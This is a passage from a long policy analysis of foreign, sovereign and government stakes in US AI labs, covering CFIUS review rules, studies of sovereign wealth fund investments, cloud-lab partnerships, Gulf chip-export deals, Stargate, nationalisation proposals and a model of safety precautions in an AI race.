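A stake with none of these rights is outside the minority rule but could still fall under the older rule on control. The *Control* section of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. That power can come from a dominant minority of the votes, a contract or a special share. An investor with 10% or less of the votes is exempt if it holds them solely for passive investment. It must not intend to exercise control or "possess or develop any purpose other than passive investment" (CustomsMobile, 2020). In the regulation's example, which appears in FindLaw's *Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, an investor's stake is not passive because it negotiated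 the right to appoint one director.

A state can also invest through someone else's fund. In one eCFR example, a foreign investor's indirect stake in an American company is exempt. The investor sits on the fund's advisory board but has no control over the fund and no special rights in the company.

Most filing is voluntary, though CFIUS can open a case itself, even years after a sale. Filing is mandatory in two situations. The first is a reviewable purchase of a company whose critical technology would need a US export licence to go to the buyer or certain of the buyer's owners. The second is a purchase that gives the buyer at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company (the threshold in the eCFR), if a foreign state holds at least 49% of the buyer. The Treasury Department warns that a buyer that fails to make a mandatory filing risks a penalty as large as the value of the deal.

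If a fund wholly owned by a foreign state bought into an American designer of export-controlled chips, the results would be as follows, ignoring exemptions for some investors from close allies.

| What the fund buys | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the fund file? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the votes and nothing else | No, if the fund is truly passive | No |
| 5% of the votes and a board observer | Yes, as a minority stake with rights | Yes, if the fund would need an export licence for the technology |
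| 30% of the votes and a board seat | Yes | Yes, because of the state's ownership |

"Critical technology" mostly means technology subject to export controls, so whether CFIUS can review a minority stake in an AI lab depends partly on export rules.

CFIUS can also approve a deal with conditions. It may bar the foreign owner from certain data or sites, require American citizens in security posts, have an outside monitor check compliance, or make the buyer sell the sensitive part of the business. It can fine companies that break these conditions. Courts cannot overturn the president's final decision on its merits, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned wind-farm company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

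### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

The best-known CFIUS case of 2018 was Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, and it involved no sovereign investor. Broadcom, the chip company that later guaranteed most of the debt behind Anthropic's chips, was legally based in Singapore at the time. It offered about $105 billion for Qualcomm in November 2017. Qualcomm's board refused, so Broadcom asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect Broadcom's candidates to the board at a meeting on 6 March 2018.

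Qualcomm took the matter to CFIUS in January. Two days before the meeting, CFIUS ordered a 30-day delay and told Broadcom to give five business days' notice before taking any step towards moving its legal home to the United States. CFIUS would probably have lost its power over the deal once Broadcom became a US company.

A Treasury official explained the concern in a letter, writing that Broadcom had a reputation for cutting research to raise profits. If it did that at Qualcomm, the United States would have less influence over the standards for 5G mobile networks, and Huawei would probably fill the gap. CFIUS later said that Broadcom had also broken the order by taking steps towards the move without giving notice. President Trump blocked the takeover on 12 March and barred all of Broadcom's candidates from standing for Qualcomm's board.

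Broadcom had not bought a controlling stake, and the main security argument was about its commercial strategy. A private owner's ordinary business decision can therefore be enough to stop a deal. This happened under the 1988 law as amended in 2007, months before Congress passed FIRRMA.

### Share prices after a state fund buys

Economists had meanwhile begun to check whether state funds behaved differently from other investors. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015) compared 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then used this to predict the return from the day before the purchase was announced to the day after, and measured how far the actual return differed.

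Shares rose by an extra 0.84% on average when a state fund bought, and by 4.82% when a private firm did. Much of the gap comes from company size rather than politics. The state funds' median target had $3.5 billion in assets, against $97 million for the private buyers, and a purchase of a given size is bigger news for a small company. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore paired 558 of the state purchases with private ones in several ways.

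| Group of purchases | Average extra return |
| --- | --- |
| Private, chosen at random | 4.03% |
| Private, in similar companies | 1.10% |
| Private, in similar companies and on similar terms | 1.81% |
| State funds | 0.50% |

The last two rows differ by 1.31 percentage points, which is the discount in the paper's title and amounts to more than $60 million of market value per purchase. The matching cannot remove every difference between state and private purchases. Nearly half of the state purchases took place during banking crises, compared with under 4% of the private ones, so only 231 private crisis purchases were available for comparison.

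A discount could mean that the funds push political aims, or that they are too timid to challenge bad managers because they fear a backlash. Bortolotti and colleagues favour the political explanation, because the market's reaction was worse when a fund took a board seat along with a larger stake. If the problem were timidity, a board seat should have helped. The reaction was worst, about 27.5 percentage points lower, when a fund under close government control bought a majority. That figure is very uncertain, because fewer than forty state purchases in the whole sample brought control.

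*Taming Leviathan*, a follow-up to this work, reports that funds can reduce the discount by signalling that they will stay passive, which also fits the political explanation.

The companies also did worse afterwards. Over three years, their return on assets fell by 2.6 percentage points relative to the matched companies, and their sales growth fell by 12.3 points. These results vary a lot from year to year. The gap in sales growth was large after one year, almost zero after two and large again after three, and the three-year figure is based on 189 observations, so the evidence for a lasting decline is weaker than the evidence on share prices.

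Other studies' findings were more favourable to the funds. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, analysed 227 purchases and 45 sales. Share prices rose by an extra 1.52% when a fund bought and fell when one sold. The gain grew with the size of the stake up to a point, then shrank. They argue that this is because a large shareholder can supervise managers and lobby for the company, but a very large one can also divert the company's wealth to itself. Slightly more than half of the companies had at least one event that suggested the fund was monitoring or influencing them.

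Fernandes, studying the funds' shareholdings, likewise found better monitoring, more foreign business and easier access to capital after large investments. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Fernandes compared companies that had a state fund as a shareholder with similar companies that didn't, while Bortolotti and colleagues used companies that had just attracted a private investor as the comparison group. Share prices usually rise when any large investor buys, so the second comparison is a better test of whether it matters that the investor is a state.

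### Politicians, home bias and diplomacy

Political influence on the funds was stronger at home than abroad. Using regressions, Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the discount at 5.28 percentage points when a fund bought a company in its own country and 0.54 points when it bought one abroad.

Bernstein and colleagues examined whether funds' investments varied with who managed them, using 2,662 deals made by 29 funds from 1984 to 2007, most of them in private companies. Funds that politicians helped to run made 45% of their deals in their home country, against 31% for other funds. The gap was about 41 percentage points once the researchers gave larger deals more weight and allowed for the use of outside managers. Funds with politicians also bought into industries where share prices were higher relative to earnings, and that ratio fell by 4.2% over the next year. It rose by 2.3% in industries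 chosen by funds with outside managers.

Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that politicians caused these patterns. Only about seven of the 29 funds had politicians in charge, and a government that wants to support local industry may both put ministers on the board and tell the fund to invest at home. The pattern is still consistent with the share-price results. The funds looked most political at home, where their governments had voters and struggling companies to look after, whereas Congress had worried about their behaviour in America.

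Foreign policy seems to affect where the funds invest. *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) used a two-stage model and found that political relations mattered more to whether a fund invested in a country than to how much it invested. The funds preferred countries with which their governments had weaker relations. They may have been seeking goodwill or leverage. But they may instead have been spreading their risks, since countries with close relations may also be neighbours with similar economies.

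There is also some evidence of political activity inside the United States. *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) found that state funds were more likely to invest in American companies that gave money to election campaigns, and that those companies gave more after the investment. The data covered funds from eight countries from 2005 to 2014, according to Newswise. Nobody has shown that the funds asked for the extra donations. If they did, the CFIUS test would not detect this, because a shareholder can benefit from a company's lobbying without a board seat or technical information.

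Fotak, who worked on the 2015 study, told the University at Buffalo (2015) that governments should judge each fund separately because the funds differ. He noted that Norway's investments showed no negative effects. CFIUS can judge funds separately when it reviews a deal, but the passive-stake test is nearly the same for every fund.

### Why private companies may be different

These researchers measured what investors expected, what companies earned and where the money went. None of them observed a fund giving orders to a company. Their findings are useful evidence on whether state ownership is bad for other shareholders, but they provide little evidence about security. If a fund obtained a company's technical secrets and passed them to its government, the company's profits might not change for years.

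The share-price method also needs a daily market price, which is why Bortolotti and colleagues left private companies out. A private company's price changes mainly when it raises money, and the new investors help to set it, so a state fund that overpaid would make the company look more valuable. When Bernstein and colleagues tried a benchmark that included private companies, they had data for only 796 deals, and the link with politicians was no longer statistically significant. *SWFs invest differently in offshore private equity* summarises a study by Johan, Knill and Mauck that did include private companies, covering 19 funds and 424 companies. When investing abroad, the funds were more likely to choose private over listed companies where investors had weak legal protection and relations between the two governments were poor. The result does not show what the funds did after they invested.

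The older purchases also differed from investments in AI labs. Only 6% were in technology companies, and only 13% put new money into the company. In the rest, the fund mostly bought existing shares, and the managers did not depend on it for cash. Private AI labs raise money by selling new shares, and few investors can fund the largest rounds. A lab that expects to need the same fund again next year has a reason to keep it happy, even if the fund has no board seat and sees no technical information. The funds have changed too. IE University found that they were lead or strategic investors, rather than passive minority partners, in more than half of the 72 sovereign deals above $1 billion between July 2024 and December 2025.

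## 2019 to mid-2025: cloud companies and then Gulf states pay for computing power

Few investors could give a frontier lab as much money as it wanted. Cloud companies were the first that could, and they would earn some of the money back by renting computing power to the lab. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in 2023. Gulf states followed, buying shares in American labs and hosting their own data centres. They needed the US government's permission to buy chips for those data centres, so their investments became part of a wider bargain between governments.

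### How a cloud company invests in a lab

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition authority, made the five companies hand over internal documents about these deals. Its staff described the terms in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from press reports and company statements that the staff collected.

| Partnership | Investment by January 2025 | Cloud spending the lab promised |
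| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The lab has to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company buys $4 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends the whole sum on the company's services over five years. If those services cost $2.5 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect paid $2.5 billion for $4 billion of shares, and it can report $4 billion of extra sales. The saving is smaller if other customers would have rented the same machines. Some of the investment may be credit for computing time instead of cash, as part of Microsoft's reportedly was.

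The arrangement also limits the cloud company's loss if the lab fails. One company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. At least one has said publicly that it decided on its investment and its cloud contract separately, but the FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies linked the two.

Amazon invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, usually when the borrower next raises money. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft instead had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, up to a cap reported as $92 billion. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, that right became a holding of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, or ten times what Microsoft had put in. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

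The labs got computing power at a discount, some of it from machines designed for their needs. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. Anthropic helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips, an alternative to Nvidia's.

In return, the cloud companies got access that ordinary shareholders would not have. The terms varied, and the FTC removed details that would identify the companies. At least one investor could see its lab's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a model on its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

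An investor without votes can still be far from passive. Under the CFIUS test, a foreign investor with the same access to unpublished technical information could face a review, however small its stake. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are American, so CFIUS cannot review their investments.

### What the competition authorities concluded

FTC staff saw three dangers. A cloud company might favour its own lab when computing power is short. Exclusive terms and technical differences might make it expensive for a lab to change supplier. The cloud company might also use what it learns as an investor to build competing products. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their report came out days before President Trump returned to office, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considered its significance under him uncertain.

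In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under British merger law. The law applies when one company's control over another rises from one legal level to the next. The CMA found that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI but had not moved up to de facto control, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, as National Technology News reported in *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

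*Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that important terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI changed during the CMA's review, including Microsoft giving up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. The CMA had already closed its inquiries into two of Anthropic's investors in 2024, in Amazon's case because Anthropic's British business was too small. The European Commission also decided that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

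Merger law fits these deals poorly because it mostly covers changes in who controls a company, while labs depend on their investors through contracts for computing power. CFIUS had a similar gap until 2018, when Congress extended its reviews to minority stakes that give investors access to technology, but competition authorities' powers have not been extended in the same way.

OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft, mainly because it wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity.

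### Why the Gulf states wanted to take part

Gulf governments had been putting oil revenue into technology for years, with mixed results. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala were large investors in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which raised $93 billion and lost heavily on the office company WeWork. Gulf governments now see AI as a way to rely less on oil. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economy by the end of the decade, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants 40% by 2031. The Emirati target is very high, given that oil and gas make up only about a quarter of the country's economy.

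The Gulf has cheap energy, plenty of land and governments that can approve large projects quickly. Before the 2026 war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, according to a model cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) and built by two of the article's authors. Two months is a small advantage, so cheap energy and ready money probably mattered more.

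The United States already restricted exports of AI chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the controls to other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because it feared that Chinese companies would get the chips through them. Gulf funds could still buy shares in American labs, subject to CFIUS review, but Gulf data centres needed a US export licence for the chips.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

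G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud.

The American and Emirati governments backed the deal with a set of security assurances. G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA. The paper says the Biden administration allowed the deal "begrudgingly". *U.S. AI Statecraft*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counts the administration's support for the deal among its important steps in the Gulf. Both accounts may be right, since officials wanted G42 to move away from China but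 did not entirely trust it.

Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties if G42 broke its promises, and enforce them through arbitration in London. The arrangement made Microsoft, a private company, partly responsible for policing a customer in which it held shares. The US government still controlled exports of the chips. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that it had received licences from two administrations to ship the equivalent of about 82,000 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, for data centres that it would run itself.

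### MGX and its chairman

Abu Dhabi began planning a separate AI fund in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT launched, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42 founded the fund, MGX, in March 2024. It aims to manage more than $100 billion, some of it from other investors. It raised close to $50 billion in 2026, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

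Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs MGX, which owns part of the labs. He also controls G42, the company that imports the chips those labs will use, and chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the fund that bought into Citigroup in 2007. It is hard to see how MGX could separate its commercial aims from the state's under this arrangement, even if it asks the labs only for a return.

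### Stargate

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, alongside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The new company would invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were to be its first shareholders. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for about 12 gigawatts.

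Most of the money has come through separate deals for each site rather than from one large pool. For the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its partners arranged about $15 billion of debt and equity to fund eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of power. Oracle planned to buy the chips, reportedly for about $40 billion, and rent them to OpenAI. The site began running in 2025.

That September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more American sites. They put the planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Much of the money was due to come from OpenAI itself, whose contract with Oracle was reportedly worth $300 billion over five years. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI reportedly gave up a planned expansion at Abilene. Stargate has produced real data centres, but investors never had the $500 billion ready to spend.

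### The exchange agreed in May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025. Just before the trip, his administration said it would scrap the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It then announced agreements under which the Gulf states would get chips in return for money and security promises.

The U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus at an event in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build the campus with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Under the reported terms, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with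 data centres in the country would get the rest.

The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and bring its security rules closer to American ones, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Saudi Arabia's deal was similar. The Public Investment Fund had just set up an AI company, Humain, which would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States across all industries. That is about two thirds of the fund's assets, so the kingdom could only meet the promise slowly or with money from other sources. Neither government published the full security terms.

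### What each side had delivered by late 2026

The Commerce Department approved no chip exports to G42 or Humain until November 2025. It then announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough for one 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Just Security reports that the department approved the exports only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

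| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips sought | 100,000 a year for G42 | 600,000 over three years for Humain |
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Chips delivered | A first batch of undisclosed size, from May 2026 | At least some, from December 2025 |
| Export rule after July 2026 | No licence needed for approved buyers, including G42 | Licence still needed |
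| Data centres | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts finished, but not yet in service | Over 6 gigawatts planned |
| Investment in the United States | MGX's stakes in labs and data centres; no public count against the promise to match capacity | $3 billion from Humain for xAI; no public count against the $600 billion |

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, finished the two Abu Dhabi buildings in December 2026 and then began testing them. They amount to 4% of the planned campus. The Straits Times puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion, while Hancock gives the same figure for all 5 gigawatts. The first is much more plausible, because $6 billion per gigawatt would not pay for the chips. In Saudi Arabia, Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi newspaper, reported that in September Humain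 was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and said it was on schedule.

The UAE's record in America is harder to check. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) mentions UAE investments in data centres, energy and chipmaking. But a fund can spend billions on American data centres without adding any capacity. In October 2025, for example, MGX and its partners, including BlackRock, agreed to buy the data-centre operator Aligned for about $40 billion. Aligned already had sites, so the deal helps fulfil the promise only if the buyers use the company to build more.

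### The July 2026 export rule

In July 2026, the United States considerably relaxed its controls on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies import the chips without a licence. The eight include Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide on applications within 30 days.

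The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon now controls. MGX gets no exemption, but the department intends to look favourably on chip exports to the UAE that involve it.

The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) that the rule also reduces the number of CFIUS filings Emirati investors have to make, because some filings are mandatory only when the buyer would need an export licence. CFIUS can still open a case itself.

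### Data centres in a war zone

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times reported that the UAE now plans to spread the later phases of the campus around the country and is considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going as planned.

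Just Security estimates that building in the UAE has probably become less profitable than building in the United States. It assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. For a 100-megawatt site at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the insurance would cost about $20 million a year and construction would cost about $130 million more. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, the delay would postpone almost $1.2 billion of revenue. Most of the lost profitability therefore comes from the delay, so a Gulf state that can still build fast may keep its advantage despite the cost of protection.

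### The case for the exchange

Supporters of building data centres in the Gulf argue that the United States needs more computing power than it can build at home. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" led by the country with the most available computing power, and sees the Gulf as the best place to add more. If American sites lack electricity, a chip in Abu Dhabi can do work that it could not have done in Texas, but if chips themselves are scarce, sending one to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American data centres.

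The other main argument is that Washington gains influence, because a country that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on American chips and cloud services has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the United States. The American Security Project, another think tank, argues that broad export controls had given up influence over the Gulf's AI industry to China. *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published by Lawfare, argues that only the United States can supply advanced chips in large numbers, so it can demand concessions and steer Gulf money towards American priorities.

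These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If China cannot supply enough good chips, the Gulf states have few alternatives, and Washington could have insisted on stricter terms. Washington also has less influence after delivery because it cannot take the chips back, though it can refuse to sell the next generation, which matters a great deal while chips improve quickly.

### The case against it

Critics worry most that China will use the chips. Some could be smuggled there, and CEPA warned that the agency responsible for stopping smuggling had too few staff and too little money. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet. The United States had limited such rentals through conditions in its export licences, but Just Security points out that these limits don't apply to buyers who no longer need a licence. General bans on certain uses and users still apply,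 and an American export-control officer works in the UAE, but the Commerce Department has less power to inspect buyers who don't need a licence.

The exchange also gives the UAE influence in Washington. OpenAI will depend on a data centre built by G42, whose controlling owner also chairs one of OpenAI's shareholders. A future president who wanted to restrict the UAE's access to chips would have to consider the harm to OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by the UAE's help in the war against Iran, and a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times (2026) called the chips a reward for that help. Military support may well justify a reward, but it doesn't make the chips more secure.

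President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, also have a conflict of interest. In January 2025, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business founded by their families. The administration first approved chips for G42 ten months later. World Liberty has denied any connection, nobody has published evidence of a bargain, and the administration had other reasons to favour the UAE. But the president's family gained financially from a man whose company needed the administration's permission to import chips. Because the security terms are still secret, outsiders cannot check whether G42 got easier treatment than another buyer would have.

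## 2024 and 2025: proposals to nationalise AI labs or bind them to the state

While the US government negotiated with Gulf rulers over exports of the best chips, a separate debate began over who should run the American labs that used them. Some writers expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI research, as it had with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Others thought such a project would make a disaster more likely, or that the government could get what it wanted without owning a lab.

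### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to follow soon after.

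Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could quickly design new weapons and break into its rivals' computers, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. Spies could erase that lead by copying the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the file has the model. He thinks a private company probably cannot keep the weights from Chinese intelligence. Good enough security would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly and moving them into secure facilities, as well as guarding the data centres.

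He also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. In his view, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for two centuries, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He expects regulation to be too slow once AI systems do AI research themselves. A single project, he argues, could give up part of its lead to work on safety, whereas competing labs would all have to agree to do so.

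Aschenbrenner calls the project mainly a forecast, but also the only sane option. He writes that it need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach nevertheless describes it as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Dubach has a point, because the state would effectively control the merged labs even if private investors kept their shares.

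Critics questioned the timing and the logic. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the dates rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet the government is only a customer for these, and often not the largest. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence is more like a nuclear weapon than like electricity. Whether that comparison holds depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could stay ahead. RAND, the American research institute, notes that rivals usually imitate and catch up, but that AGI might be an exception. It adds that people on both sides often rely on intuition.

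In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have stayed private. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which would oblige a chipmaker to serve the project before its commercial customers. Neither request dealt with safety or with protecting the results from spies.

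### Control without ownership

Other writers on AI policy expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government would gradually gain control of the labs through contracts, security clearances and rules, and would take ownership only as a last resort. It might begin by requiring reports on large training runs, then station officials inside the labs, vet their customers, and eventually require its approval for each training run or appoint directors.

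They had practical reasons for expecting this. Some frontier labs are parts of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and a takeover would be expensive and meet fierce legal resistance. It would also remove the competition that policymakers credit for America's lead. The government mainly wants to control military uses and foreign access, which it can do without running the labs' commercial business.

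The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, describes a similar progression. The government first demands to see what labs are doing, then requires its permission for some releases, and later brings labs into classified work. Full nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. The essay predicts that the labs will end up much like defence contractors, with private owners, cleared staff and a duty to put the government first in an emergency.

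### What a contract can and cannot secure

A state has less need to own a lab when a contract can specify more of what it wants from the lab. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) develops a theory of the choice between ownership and contracting, with prisons in mind. In the model, a manager runs a facility for the government and can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. No contract can describe these changes in advance, so the facility's owner decides whether to make them.

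A private contractor can cut costs without asking, and keeps the saving while the government bears the loss of quality. But to get paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate a new price, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally. A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change and gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government could use the same ideas with somebody else in the job.

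| Who runs the facility | Share of savings | Share of the harm to quality | Share of gains from improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor who owns it | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Employee whose ideas are useless without them | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Employee whose ideas keep half their value without them | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose a manager could save $10 million on security with $5 million of effort, but the cut would do $9 million of damage. After subtracting the effort, the contractor would gain $5 million and make the cut, although society would lose $4 million. An employee would get at most $0.5 million for the effort and would not bother. Suppose instead that $6 million of effort would produce a $20 million improvement. The contractor would get $10 million and go ahead, but the employee in the last row would get only $5 million and would not.

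Contracting is therefore always cheaper in this model, but quality may be higher or lower. State ownership is better when cost cuts do almost as much harm as they save, and either improvements matter little or state employees have about as much reason as contractors to make them. The case for state ownership is stronger when contracts are awarded corruptly and weaker when politicians use public jobs to reward supporters.

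Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers, because innovation is very important in making weapons and a contract can set performance requirements, but they favour public armed forces because no contract can foresee every emergency. If a private company held the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, whereas it can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason.

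A frontier lab has something in common with both. Innovation is vital, and a contract can require background checks and guarded buildings. But a contract can't as easily specify in advance when an AI model is too dangerous to release, and a lab that cuts back on testing keeps the saving while the public bears most of the risk. The theory also leaves out most competition. Labs sell largely to private customers, who will notice a bad product but probably not poor protection against spies. So the theory gives the state a good reason to set and check security standards. The case for state ownership is weaker while private innovation matters so much, but it would become stronger if an AI model became a weapon that its owner could withhold or use.

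### The number of teams and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the kind of race between labs that Aschenbrenner describes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

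Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ per unit, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n teams. These effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, five teams each choose 2/5, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Two teams choose 2/2, which means full precautions and no risk.

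| What the teams know | Risk with five teams | Risk with two teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Knowing about capabilities makes things worse because teams can see when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how far behind the next team is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it sets precautions at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk. More teams usually mean more danger. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger by making it more likely that a strong and therefore careful team wins.

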